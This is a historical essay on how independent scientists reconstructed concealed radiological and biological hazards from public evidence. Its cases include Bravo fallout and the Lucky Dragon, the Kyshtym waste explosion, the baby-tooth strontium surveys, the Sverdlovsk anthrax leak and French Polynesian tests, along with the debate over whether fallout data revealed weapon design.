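The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 80 nautical miles from Bikini and 14 miles outside the danger area when the bomb exploded. White ash fell on it for hours. By the time it reached its home port of Yaizu on March 14, the men had blistered skin and were losing their hair. The AEC learned about the crew from news reports.

Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, first measured some of the boat's tuna, which had already reached the city's fish market. An ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute on his instrument, and one of the boat's tuna gave 60,000, according to Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026). He took the night train to Yaizu, tested the boat and the crew, and collected dust. *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons by presenting data* (Mizukawa, 2015) recounts that he wrote to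 the chairman of the AEC on March 17 to ask which radioactive elements the dust might contain, so that doctors could limit the harm to the crew. He never received an answer.

The AEC would not say what was in the ash because it feared that this would reveal how the bomb worked. American specialists in Japan also refused, and told the Japanese doctors that they did not need to know this to treat the crew. The doctors did not believe them. Different elements collect in different organs, so with a list of the elements in the ash, the doctors would at least have known where to look. Any fission explosion produces strontium and iodine, so the AEC could have named these and the other main biological dangers while withholding the proportions and the rarer substances, which might have revealed more about the bomb.

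Despite the secrecy, Japanese scientists soon worked out what the fallout contained, because they had samples of the ash. On March 18 chemists at the University of Tokyo, led by Kenjiro Kimura, began separating it into its elements. By May they had identified about 30 radioactive substances, including uranium-237. Other reports from Japan mentioned strontium-90. Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, so the scientists gave their findings to the newspapers, which annoyed American officials. Like Webb when he traced Kodak's fogged film, they needed a sample and good instruments but no access to secret documents.

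The Japanese also withheld evidence. Eisenbud flew to Tokyo for the AEC but could not examine the crew, who feared that the Americans would treat them as research material. He obtained some urine samples and small portions of the ash. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that he cited estimates that the men had received about 70 roentgens, but thought the true figure could be two, ten or a hundred times higher. Later research put the dose at 290 roentgens.

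Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told the press on March 31 that the boat "must have been well within the danger area". Hewlett and Holl found that all the available evidence contradicted him. Strauss had privately told the White House press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, released on March 31, he said he was publishing only the parts of his report to the president that would not compromise national security. But the boat's position was not secret, because the crew had recorded it in their log.

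Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radioman, died in September. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver disease that radiation may have worsened. A 2013 Defense Department study suggested that his treatment might have contributed. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for the losses without admitting liability.

Japanese scientists also tested American officials' public claims about the sea. The US embassy had announced in March that currents would make any radioactivity harmless within a few miles and undetectable within 500 miles. In May Japan's Fisheries Agency sent 22 scientists to check. They measured more than 7,000 counts a minute in a liter of water 350 miles from the test site. The radioactivity had stayed concentrated in the currents instead of spreading evenly, and it was passing from plankton to small fish to tuna. By July a cannery on the American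 West Coast had found three radioactive tuna from Japan. The State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo, to keep the news under control.

### What the ash showed about the bomb

In July 1954 Nishiwaki began a lecture tour of Europe, partly paid for by donations from Osaka. In Belgium he met Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the Manhattan Project during the war, and gave him a memo with the Japanese measurements. Rotblat saw that the figures did not fit the claim by the hydrogen bomb's supporters that it was cleaner than the bombs dropped on Japan. By October he had concluded that Bravo was "a very dirty bomb".

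He reasoned from the difference between fission and fusion. Fission leaves fragments that are mostly radioactive, and the more energy it releases, the more fragments it leaves. Fusion joins light atoms and leaves no such fragments, although the neutrons it gives off can make nearby material radioactive. If nearly all of Bravo's energy had come from fusion, the explosion would have produced few fission products for its size. The Japanese data pointed to a great many, so much of the energy must have come from fission. TIME's *The U-Bomb* later set out the same argument for general readers.

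Rotblat was right. Wellerstein attributes 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons to fission, so the test produced as many fission products as about 670 Hiroshima bombs. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961, the largest ever, was more than three times as powerful but got only about 1.5 megatons from fission, so it produced less than a sixth as many fission products as Bravo. To judge the danger from fallout, people need to know the total yield, how much of it comes from fission, and whether the fireball touches the ground.

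Rotblat's finding implied that any similar bomb exploded near the ground would spread lethal dust somewhere, however well forecasters predicted the wind. American officials had blamed the accident on an unexpected shift in the wind, which suggested that better forecasting would prevent a repeat. In December Rotblat told the philosopher Bertrand Russell about his finding. Russell warned of the danger on BBC radio and then organized the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, an appeal by eleven prominent figures against nuclear weapons.

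### Calculating a dose

The ash from one boat could help explain why the fallout was so radioactive, but not how far a lethal dose had reached. For that, an outsider needed to know how quickly the radiation faded. The AEC had published a formula for this in 1950, in its handbook *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*. Five years later federal civil defense officials still relied on it in a draft bulletin that McCool (1955), the AEC's secretary, circulated to the commissioners. A common form of the rule is:

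R(t) = R1 × t^−1.2

R(t) is the radiation rate t hours after the explosion, and R1 is the rate at one hour. Each time the number of hours increases sevenfold, the rate falls to about a tenth. After a day it is about 2% of R1.

Adding up the rate over the time someone is exposed, from hour ta to hour tb, gives the dose:

dose = 5 × R1 × (ta^−0.2 − tb^−0.2)

The 5 comes from dividing by 0.2 when integrating the first formula. Suppose R1 is 100 roentgens an hour, fallout reaches a village at hour 4, and people stay outdoors until hour 36. Then 4^−0.2 is about 0.758 and 36^−0.2 is about 0.488. Multiplying the difference, 0.27, by 5 × 100 gives a dose of about 135 roentgens, which would make some people sick but probably kill few of them. At ten times the initial rate, the dose would be 1,350 roentgens, which would kill nearly everyone.

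Half of the 135 roentgens received by hour 36 arrives before hour 11, so a warning in the morning would prevent much more exposure than one in the evening. If the villagers stayed until hour 50, roughly when the Navy landed at Rongelap, they would receive half of their total dose by hour 12. The AEC later estimated that radiation in an ordinary basement would be about a tenth of the outdoor level. People who entered one at hour 4 would therefore receive about 14 roentgens by hour 36 instead of 135.

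Outsiders can also work backwards from a later measurement. If someone measures 1 roentgen an hour on a beach 48 hours after an explosion, R1 was about 104 roentgens an hour, and the second formula gives the dose to anyone who had been there since the fallout arrived. The result is approximate, because rain washes fallout away and the mixture does not decay exactly as the formulas assume. It also leaves out the dose from fallout that people breathe in or swallow.

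### Two outside estimates and an official one

Ralph Lapp, another physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, used unclassified information to estimate how much land a bomb like Bravo could contaminate. Several of the facts he needed were public by then. The AEC had published the decay formula, newspapers had put the yield at about 14 megatons, and people knew roughly how far from Bikini the fishermen and islanders had been. Lapp thought fallout had changed the scale of the danger. His *Civil Defenses Outmoded by New H-Bombs*, an extract from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the 7 square miles struck at Hiroshima with the 300 that the 1952 device had covered with blast and heat, and presented Bravo's fallout as the next jump in scale.

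He published two different figures for the contaminated area. He first estimated in the *Bulletin* that a 15-megaton bomb exploded near the ground would give everyone within 4,000 square miles a "serious to lethal dose" in the first day, as TIME reported in the autumn of 1954. In a second *Bulletin* article, in February 1955, he described an ellipse of about 10,000 square miles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955), a newsletter. He calculated that 28 bombs could cover the industrial heart of the United States, home to 50 million people.

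On February 15, about a week after the second article, the AEC released its own figure of 7,000 square miles. Strauss (1955), the AEC chairman, said in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* that survival in this area might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. The civil defense officials' draft bulletin contained the same figure and a larger one for a lower dose.

| Estimate | Area in square miles | What it counts |
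|---|---|---|
| Lapp, autumn 1954 | 4,000 | A "serious to lethal" dose in the first day |
| Lapp, February 1955 | About 10,000 | Danger to people outside the blast area; the Federation's summary gives no dose |
| AEC, February 15, 1955 | About 7,000 | A threat to life for at least some people who stay outdoors for 36 hours |
| Draft civil defense bulletin, February 1955 | Nearly 14,000 | 100 roentgens or more within one to two days |

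Lapp's first figure and the AEC's used different thresholds, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean that Lapp made a serious underestimate. The AEC's area was cigar-shaped, about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide, or about 6,900 square miles if treated as an ellipse. Near its far end, 190 miles downwind, the 36-hour dose was about 300 roentgens, enough to threaten the lives of 5 to 10% of people in the open. The belt in which nearly everyone would have been at risk of dying was 140 miles long and up to 20 miles wide, or about 2,200 square miles by the same calculation.

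The closest match to "serious to lethal" may be the area that received at least 500 roentgens, which the draft bulletin described as 160 miles long and up to 40 wide. That is about 5,000 square miles, so Lapp's estimate was about 20% too low by this standard. If he meant the area that received at least 100 roentgens, his estimate was too low by a factor of more than three. The difference between his one day of exposure and the AEC's 36 hours matters much less. Where fallout arrives four hours after the explosion, staying outdoors for 36 hours instead of 24 adds only about 14% to the dose.

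The official figure was also partly a reconstruction. The wind had carried the fallout away from the rafts set out to measure it, so the AEC had readings from only 25 points on five atolls and calculated the rest. The dose varied greatly over short distances. In the northwest of Rongelap Atoll it was 2,300 roentgens over 36 hours, but farther south, at about the same distance from the explosion, it was 150. Wellerstein shows that military agencies later drew very different maps of the same test, some showing the fallout reaching 50 to 100 miles farther than the best-known version does. Lapp could get the scale of the fallout right without secret data, but neither he nor the AEC could map its edge precisely.

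### Did Lapp force the AEC's hand?

The AEC had prepared its statement on fallout before Lapp's February article could have prompted it, though the timing might suggest that he brought about the disclosure. Strauss told reporters on December 17, 1954, that his staff was studying fallout and that he hoped to publish information later. By early February the statement was ready, and the civil defense agency had drafted its bulletin to go out at the same time. The government then decided not to release the statement.

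Val Peterson, the head of the civil defense agency, protested in a February 10 letter to Strauss that the data had been available for nearly a year and the government had done nothing to tell Americans how large the problem was. State and local officials, who were legally responsible for civil defense, had no basis for planning. Newspapers were printing everything from reassurance about the fishermen to predictions of uninhabitable land hundreds of miles from an explosion. Peterson proposed that if Strauss could not publish his statement, the AEC could declassify the figures in the bulletin and let Peterson send it out quietly.

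Peterson did not name Lapp, but Lapp's first article was probably among the press stories that made silence harder to defend. It may also have encouraged Strauss's promise in December. The second article appeared at about the time of Peterson's letter, and the AEC published the full statement five days after the letter. James Hagerty, the White House press secretary, said President Dwight Eisenhower had approved the release to stress the need for peace and disarmament and to show Americans how to protect themselves. Hagerty's explanation does not rule out Lapp's influence, since officials had little reason to credit an outside critic. The evidence suggests only that Lapp added to the pressure for a release that Peterson and others inside the government already wanted.

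The AEC delayed partly to protect the bomb's design and partly, it said, because it was still studying the data. But by February the main obstacle seems to have been diplomatic. Peterson cited the "international situation" and fears that the statement would have a dramatic impact around the world. He did not mention any risk to weapons secrets. The AEC's staff had already approved the contents of his draft bulletin, which gave distances and doses but did not describe the bomb.

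The reaction abroad was mild. Six days after the release, the Operations Coordinating Board's *Preliminary Report on Overseas Reaction to the AEC Report* found little foreign coverage and signs of widespread press interest only in Japan. This was partly luck, because Britain's announcement that it would build hydrogen bombs had pushed the story aside. The board, which coordinated foreign policy across the government, found no comment from the Soviet Union, although Soviet scientists could now read the figures too.

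Strauss was more forthcoming about what enemy bombs might do to Americans than about what American tests had already done. He assured readers that the hazard from the Nevada tests had been "successfully confined" to the test site. But on May 19, 1953, after the Harry test, a federal health officer had asked the sheriff and the radio station in St. George, Utah, to tell people to take cover. Hewlett and Holl report that someone there could have received as much as 6 roentgens. Strauss also wrote that no community had received a third of the yearly limit for atomic workers. A third of that limit was about 5 roentgens. His claim may have been true of the doses people received, because most of the town had gone indoors.

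## How well can outsiders reconstruct other concealed hazards from public data?

Outside scientists worked out the main facts about Bravo within a year, but other concealed hazards took them from about ten to nearly eighty years. They were usually right that something had happened and roughly where, but less reliable about how much had escaped and why.

### The Urals accident in the ecology journals

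Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist, had been in exile in London for three years when *New Scientist* asked him to write about dissident scientists. In *Two decades of dissidence*, Medvedev (1976) mentioned in passing that nuclear waste buried near the Urals town of Blagoveshensk had overheated in 1958 and exploded "like a violent volcano", killing hundreds. The explosion was actually a chemical one in a waste tank at the Mayak plant near Kyshtym in September 1957, so he had the year, place and cause wrong.

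Medvedev had not realized that this would be news to Western experts. Patterson (1979), reviewing Medvedev's later book on the accident, reports that Sir John Hill, the chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "a figment of the imagination". Medvedev then set out to prove from published Soviet research that the accident had happened.

He knew where to look because in 1958 he had turned down a job at one of the secret stations studying the contaminated area. He would have had to accept censorship, including a ban on publishing. The names of colleagues who took such jobs vanished from the journals until the late 1960s, when censors began to allow papers on radioactivity in lakes, plants and animals. These papers described the contamination as "experimental" and did not say where it was.

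Medvedev searched these papers for things that no experiment could explain. One described radiation that had killed whole stands of mature trees and done more damage on the windward side of the forest. Soviet scientists had presented some of this work at a 1971 conference in Geneva, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked them a question about it.

Ecologists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory repeated the search after Medvedev visited them. One of them, Stanley Auerbach, explained their reasoning to American regulators in a May 1979 briefing, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). Soviet scientists had collected 21 contaminated deer, which range widely, so the area had to be large. Some soil held 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square meter. An experimenter would have needed 85,000 curies to contaminate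 25 square kilometers that heavily. Only one part of the Soviet Union had the right combination of trees, soils and lakes, and it was in Chelyabinsk Province, which one of the papers had named.

The papers also contained a clue to the cause. Fission produces strontium-90 and cesium-137 with roughly equal radioactivity, and they decay at almost the same rate, so their ratio stays close to one for years. The Soviet samples contained over 100 times as much strontium as cesium. A bomb or a damaged reactor would have released both, so something must have removed the cesium first, which pointed to chemically processed waste from a plutonium plant. Auerbach suggested that heat had driven off the cesium or that Soviet chemists had extracted it to irradiate food.

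Medvedev estimated that one lake held a billion curies of strontium-90, more than all of Hanford's waste tanks. He had assumed that everything deposited in the surrounding area washed into the lake and stayed there. Auerbach thought the estimate was far too high, and his team put the figure at 100,000 to a million curies.

In July 1980, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach concluded in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* that the accident appeared to be confirmed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, they thought the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of waste. They estimated that at least 25 to 100 square kilometers were heavily contaminated, and that contamination across more than 1,000 square kilometers might be well above the background from weapons tests.

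### A rival explanation and a silent agency

Soran and Stillman (1982), two scientists at Los Alamos, disagreed in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a study requested by the Department of Energy. They noted that the dispute bore on how the United States disposed of its own nuclear waste. They accepted that the area was contaminated but blamed years of carelessness. They argued that reactor cooling water had polluted the Techa River and that acid fumes from the plant had killed the vegetation. They thought officials had burned down villages to stop farmers returning to a dangerous river, and that the "volcano" might have been a blast to dig the foundations of a reactor.

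Part of this was right. Mayak had contaminated the Techa, and the two scientists suspected that wind could spread radioactive dust from a dried-out waste lake, as it had from Lake Karachai in 1967. They even described how dried waste might explode chemically. But they thought a series of minor incidents was more likely than a disaster. Acid rain also could not explain the strontium.

The CIA had known for years that something serious had happened. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, quotes a May 1958 CIA report based on accounts from Soviet visitors to the Brussels World's Fair. Another, from March 1959, described the accident's effects on Kamensk-Uralskiy, a nearby city. According to that report, shops selling milk and meat closed as a precaution, and trains and trucks brought in new food two days later. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing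 small radiation counters that ordinary people could not get.

These reports became public in November 1977, after Critical Mass, an American group critical of nuclear power, requested them. The CIA's reply, reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, lists 14 documents the agency released and 15 it withheld. Three of the 14 were press items, and the CIA had deleted parts of the other 11.

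A year later, an advisory panel suggested that the CIA publish an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a CIA memo to the agency's director, recommended against it because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear power and waste, and the agency could "get caught in the middle". The memo did not claim that an unclassified account would endanger a source.

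The same memo called a massive waste explosion "a scientifically incredible event". Rabl therefore goes too far in crediting the CIA with a clear picture of the accident by 1960. The agency had informants and aerial photographs, but in 1978 its scientific staff still rejected the explanation that Medvedev had nearly worked out from journals. The Department of Energy, which had its own waste tanks, had told Congress in January 1978 that it could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded.

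Britain's Atomic Energy Authority also showed little interest. In July 1986, less than three months after Chernobyl, it told Parliament that it had done no specific research on the "alleged accident" (Hansard, 1986).

The Soviet government confirmed the explosion in June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that a deputy minister described a radioactive trail 105 kilometers long and 8 to 9 wide, and that the official news agency said nobody had been hurt. That trail covers roughly 900 square kilometers, close to the larger of Oak Ridge's two figures. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, give 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometers, using a much lower contamination threshold. These Russian scientists judged that the outside explanations were essentially correct. Oak Ridge's list of possible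 causes had included the actual one, a reaction between nitrates and acetates.

### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

American scientists had a more direct way to measure strontium-90 in people. The AEC's Project Sunshine had secretly collected bones from the dead, but the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information asked children to send in their baby teeth. Its volunteers, led by the physician Louise Reiss, eventually collected about 320,000 teeth.

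The crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and in early infancy, and takes up strontium as bone does. The finished crown exchanges very little with the rest of the body, so a tooth that falls out at seven still holds strontium from the mother's diet and the baby's milk. The survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, urged families to act at once because the teeth children were losing were irreplaceable evidence.

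Rosenthal, a scientist who analyzed the teeth, expressed the relationship as a formula:

C = X × P + Y × Q

The amount of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in a tooth's crown is C = XP + YQ, where P and Q are the amounts in the child's body before and after birth, and X and Y are the shares of the crown formed in each period. X is 0.32 and Y is 0.68 for a baby incisor, compared with 0.05 and 0.95 for a second molar. If the level triples after birth, from 1 unit to 3, the incisor will contain 2.36 units and the molar 2.90. Scientists who compared one year's incisors with the next year's molars could therefore mistake a difference between teeth for a rise in fallout.

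Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, based on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* reported that teeth and bones took up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could stand in for bones. Strontium levels had almost tripled since testing began, according to an encyclopedia article also titled *Baby Tooth Survey*. In later results, children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium as those born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, though Medical Xpress (2009) gives the later birth year as 1964.

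Parents could not tell from these figures how likely their children were to get sick. A fiftyfold increase from almost nothing may still be a small dose. The survey measured absorption but did not follow the children to see who became ill, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out. The families had also volunteered, so they may have differed from others in relevant ways, such as how much milk they drank.

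Even so, the survey gave the public measurements that did not come from the agency testing the bombs. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, cited them when he urged the Senate to support the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests. Another federal agency, the Public Health Service, had paid for much of the work. The Missouri Encyclopedia says that it gave the committee several large grants in 1959 to build a laboratory, where steel plates from a First World War battleship shielded the radiation counter. Steel made before 1945 contains no fallout that could disturb the readings.

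Switzerland made the same measurements through a government program, starting with children born in 1950. When the program's budget shrank, it stopped collecting teeth from children born between 1972 and 1980, according to *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*. Switzerland restarted the program after Chernobyl and used it to reassure people that strontium had not significantly contaminated their food.

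### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city about 100 kilometers north of Kyshtym. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that a military biology laboratory in the city had released anthrax spores into the air, in which case the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

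Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for that treaty, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. Contaminated meat does cause anthrax outbreaks, and he had reason to doubt American accusations. In 1981 the United States had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking villagers in Southeast Asia with a poison called "yellow rain", but Meselson and his colleagues found the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States, where they described 96 cases of anthrax, 79 of them intestinal. He said their account fit what doctors knew about the disease. But he was relying on evidence the Soviet government had selected, and he could not visit the city.

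Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept evidence that contradicted the official account. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records, but Abramova and Grinberg hid tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The victims had severe bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, a sign that they had inhaled the spores. The pathologists published their findings with American colleagues in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

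By then Meselson had taken a team to the city. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors and victims' families, using a list of the dead that officials had compiled to compensate relatives. The team asked where each victim had been during the day in early April. When they mapped the answers, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone about four kilometers long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

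The team then checked weather records from the city's airport. The wind had blown steadily along this line for most of Monday, April 2, but not on the other days just before the outbreak. Tainted meat could not explain the pattern, because people all over the city would have eaten it.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which Meselson and his colleagues published in *Science* in November 1994, concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory. The team could not determine how much had escaped, and their estimates ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how many spores it takes to infect someone. American military intelligence had earlier suggested as much as 10 kilograms.

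President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, had already said in May 1992 that the military was to blame. But Russia has never published a full account, so outsiders still depend on former insiders to learn what went wrong inside the building.

### Fallout and old weather

Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton University, and the journalist Tomas Statius reconstructed the fallout from the atmospheric nuclear tests that France conducted in French Polynesia from 1966 to 1974. They published *Toxique*, a book on the tests, in March 2021. They combined computer models of the wind with measurements from about 2,000 pages of military records, which France had declassified in 2013 after victims' groups went to court.

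Their most important case was the Centaure test of July 17, 1974. The planners had expected the cloud to drift north, but it stayed lower than predicted and reached Tahiti, the most populous island, about 42 hours later. Nobody warned the residents. Philippe and his colleagues calculated that about 110,000 people, most of the territory's population at the time, could have received more than one millisievert in a year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm, and one is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year.

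French law used one millisievert as the threshold for compensation. The official dose estimates, published by France's Atomic Energy Commission in 2006, put most Tahitians just below it. Philippe's team found that these estimates were sometimes too low by a factor of two or more, partly because they left out some sources of exposure, such as drinking contaminated rainwater. Someone with an official dose of 0.6 millisieverts would qualify if the true dose was twice as high.

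But crossing a legal threshold does not mean that radiation caused a person's illness. In 2023 Florent de Vathaire and colleagues, at a French public research institute, estimated that the tests had caused about 2.3% of thyroid cancers in French Polynesia. Both findings can be correct, because a small dose spread across most of a population can entitle many people to claim compensation while causing few additional cancers.

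President Emmanuel Macron said in July 2021 that France owed French Polynesia "a debt", and promised to open more archives. The Atomic Energy Commission defended its estimates. According to documents that the French news organization Disclose obtained in 2025, the commission's response to *Toxique* cost more than €90,000 and included 5,000 printed copies of a booklet giving its own account. In June 2025 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that France apologize and abolish the one-millisievert threshold. Without the threshold, claimants would no longer have to depend on either side's calculation.

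Philippe also led *Fallout from U.S. Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in New Mexico and Nevada*, a July 2023 reconstruction of fallout from the Trinity test and 93 explosions in Nevada. The team combined government data on each explosion with a modern reconstruction of the weather at the time, then calculated hour by hour where particles would land on a grid of 10-kilometer squares. They found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days. The study estimates what landed on the ground, not what people ate or breathed, so the results can't show how large a radiation dose anyone received.

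Parts of New Mexico had received more fallout than some counties where the government already compensated residents. New Mexico campaigners had argued this for years, and they used the new maps in Congress. In July 2025, eighty years after Trinity, Congress extended compensation to people who had lived in New Mexico during the tests.

### What the reconstructions needed

| Hazard | Main evidence | Errors and gaps | Time until an outside reconstruction |
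|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Soviet ecology papers; emigrants' accounts | Medvedev's date, place and cause; Los Alamos's rejection of an accident | 19 years to Medvedev's article, 23 to the Oak Ridge paper in *Science* |
| Strontium-90 in St. Louis, early 1950s | Baby teeth | No evidence about illness | About 10 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Victims' movements, autopsies, wind records | Meselson's early trust in the meat story; amount uncertain by a factor of over 100 | 15 years |
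| Centaure test, 1974 | Declassified measurements; weather models | Doses close to the legal threshold and still disputed | 47 years |
| Trinity test, 1945 | Government test data; reconstructed weather | Deposits on the ground, not doses | 78 years |

Each hazard left a trace that lasted long enough for someone to study. Strontium-90 decays slowly, and the Sverdlovsk pathologists had preserved their samples. Researchers also relied on records that others had made for ordinary purposes. The airport in Sverdlovsk logged the wind for pilots, and the Soviet ecologists were studying how strontium moves through a lake.

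The researchers also had to be free to publish. Medvedev could publish his findings because he was in London, while Abramova and Grinberg kept theirs hidden for over a decade. In the French case, the state released the crucial data only because a court fight forced it to. Government-funded researchers could sometimes contradict their funder. Oak Ridge worked for the Department of Energy, but its scientists concluded that the kind of explosion the department had ruled out had probably happened.

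This list contains only hazards that somebody eventually found. It leaves out any release of short-lived iodine-131 that nobody measured at the time, and accidents whose witnesses never emigrated and whose records burned. People may also still believe some wrong reconstructions. If the Soviet Union had survived, for example, Meselson's early judgment might still be the best-known independent opinion on Sverdlovsk.

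The method also works only after something has escaped, so no outsider could have discovered the fault in Chernobyl's control rods by testing milk or mapping the wind before the accident on April 26, 1986.

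## Can a hazard be reviewed openly without helping others build the weapon?

The radioactive dust that endangers people downwind of a nuclear test is also a sample of the weapon. Japanese chemists analyzed the ash from one fishing boat to find out what the crew had been exposed to, and Rotblat used their figures to work out how much of the Bravo test's energy came from fission. Soviet weapons scientists could do the same, so officials who wanted to keep fallout data secret had a serious argument for doing so.

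### What Soviet scientists did with the AEC's figures

In August 1955, six months after the AEC published its figures on Bravo's fallout, the Soviet scientist Emanuel (1955) used them to study the bomb in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*. He took the AEC's doses at six distances from the explosion and worked out the wind speed from an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and reports of when ash began falling on the *Lucky Dragon*. He then scaled up the fallout from a small Soviet atomic test to see what kind of bomb would have produced those doses.

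He calculated that if the only fission had been in the atomic explosion that sets off a hydrogen bomb, the dose 300 kilometers away should have been 23 times lower than it was. When he assumed instead that fission had supplied all 14 megatons, his calculated doses almost matched the AEC's. He concluded that the bomb contained a large quantity of fissile material, and cited an article in which Rotblat had said much the same.

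When Emanuel checked his method against a 1953 Soviet test, his results were too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which he considered acceptable. By Wellerstein's figures, fission supplied about two-thirds of Bravo's energy, and a method with errors that large cannot distinguish two-thirds from all of it. The report shows that a rival weapons program learned something about a bomb from official safety data. It probably did not help anyone build one, because the Soviet Union tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb only three months later, on November 22, 1955.

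Emanuel's colleague N. N. Semenov had proposed the scaling formula. Such dose estimates took only a few lines of arithmetic. They were used for intelligence, and Soviet scientists also used them before their own tests to protect people and animals in the path of the cloud.

The AEC could not have kept the Soviet Union ignorant by withholding its figures, because the wind carried the debris there. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes how Soviet aircraft collected it between March and June 1954, flying 390,000 kilometers over the Soviet Union and China. Bravo's cloud apparently passed south of the patrols, and the air held about a hundredth of the radioactivity the scientists had expected. They noticed that used oil on the engine covers had picked up about as much as the filters, so they coated the aircraft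 with a glue they could wash off and test. Their samples were good enough to identify the American tests as thermonuclear.

The Soviet government therefore had a source of its own, while a civil defense official in Ohio had only what the AEC published.

### Did debris give away the hydrogen bomb?

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, made the stronger claim that fallout from the American test code-named Mike, in November 1952, may have given the Soviet Union the central idea of the hydrogen bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs, who many people believed had passed on the idea, left Los Alamos in 1946, and the design he knew about did not work. American scientists found the working design, which they tested in Mike, in 1951.

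Hirsch and Mathews relied heavily on interviews with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe told them that competent scientists could have used Mike's debris to infer a condition inside the bomb that was the "key to the whole business". Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had both wanted to postpone the test, and later said they had expected it to help the Soviet program. Bush had seen how much American scientists learned from the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb, including the bomb's type.

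The best evidence comes from Bethe, who said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the idea by studying debris the United States had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. This is one man's memory of a conversation almost thirty years earlier, but he had little reason to invent it.

The evidence about the Soviet Union is much weaker. Hirsch and Mathews did not know whether Soviet scientists had used the debris. Bethe thought they probably had but could not prove it. He considered the three years between Mike and the Soviet bomb about the right time to analyze the fallout and build a weapon, but that gap is also consistent with Soviet physicists finding the idea themselves. Bethe did not know how China had gone from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in only 32 months.

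Kurchatov and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. They called their 1954 work the first comprehensive Soviet study of this kind. They cite an earlier sampling of Mike's debris in March 1953, four months after the explosion, that yielded about half a microcurie. They thought a thorough analysis needed about 50. The 1954 samples were better, but the team's report is dated February 1955, nine months before the Soviet test. Designers may have heard the results earlier.

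Lars-Erik De Geer, who analyzed fallout for Sweden's defense research agency, doubted that Bethe's clue would have been enough. In *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb* (De Geer, 1991), he pointed out that American scientists had published data in 1955 and 1962 from which anyone could have worked out the condition Bethe meant. Swedish scientists had also realized from theory that a hydrogen bomb would need it. They did not learn from either source how the Americans had achieved it.

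De Geer proposed a different clue and looked for it in debris from a four-megaton Chinese test in November 1976. A Swedish aircraft had collected a strong sample nine days after the explosion, and De Geer combined his laboratory's measurements with those from an American laboratory. He found the clue, although it depended on a small difference between two larger numbers.

De Geer's analysis shows that debris from at least one hydrogen bomb carried a trace of the central idea. But he first wrote it up in 1981, after the American government had declassified that idea in September 1980, so he knew what to look for. Working out an unknown design from debris is much harder than finding signs of a known one. His data from Mike, the explosion that mattered most, were also not good enough to test his clue. He still thought it highly probable that debris had helped the hydrogen bomb spread from country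 to country, but that remains an inference.

### Pollution controls that hid a plant

At Hanford, officials worried about revealing how the plant kept its neighbors safe. The Defense Department had objected to the AEC's 1949 pamphlet, *Handling Radioactive Wastes in the Atomic Energy Program*, because Soviet plants could use the same pollution controls to avoid detection.

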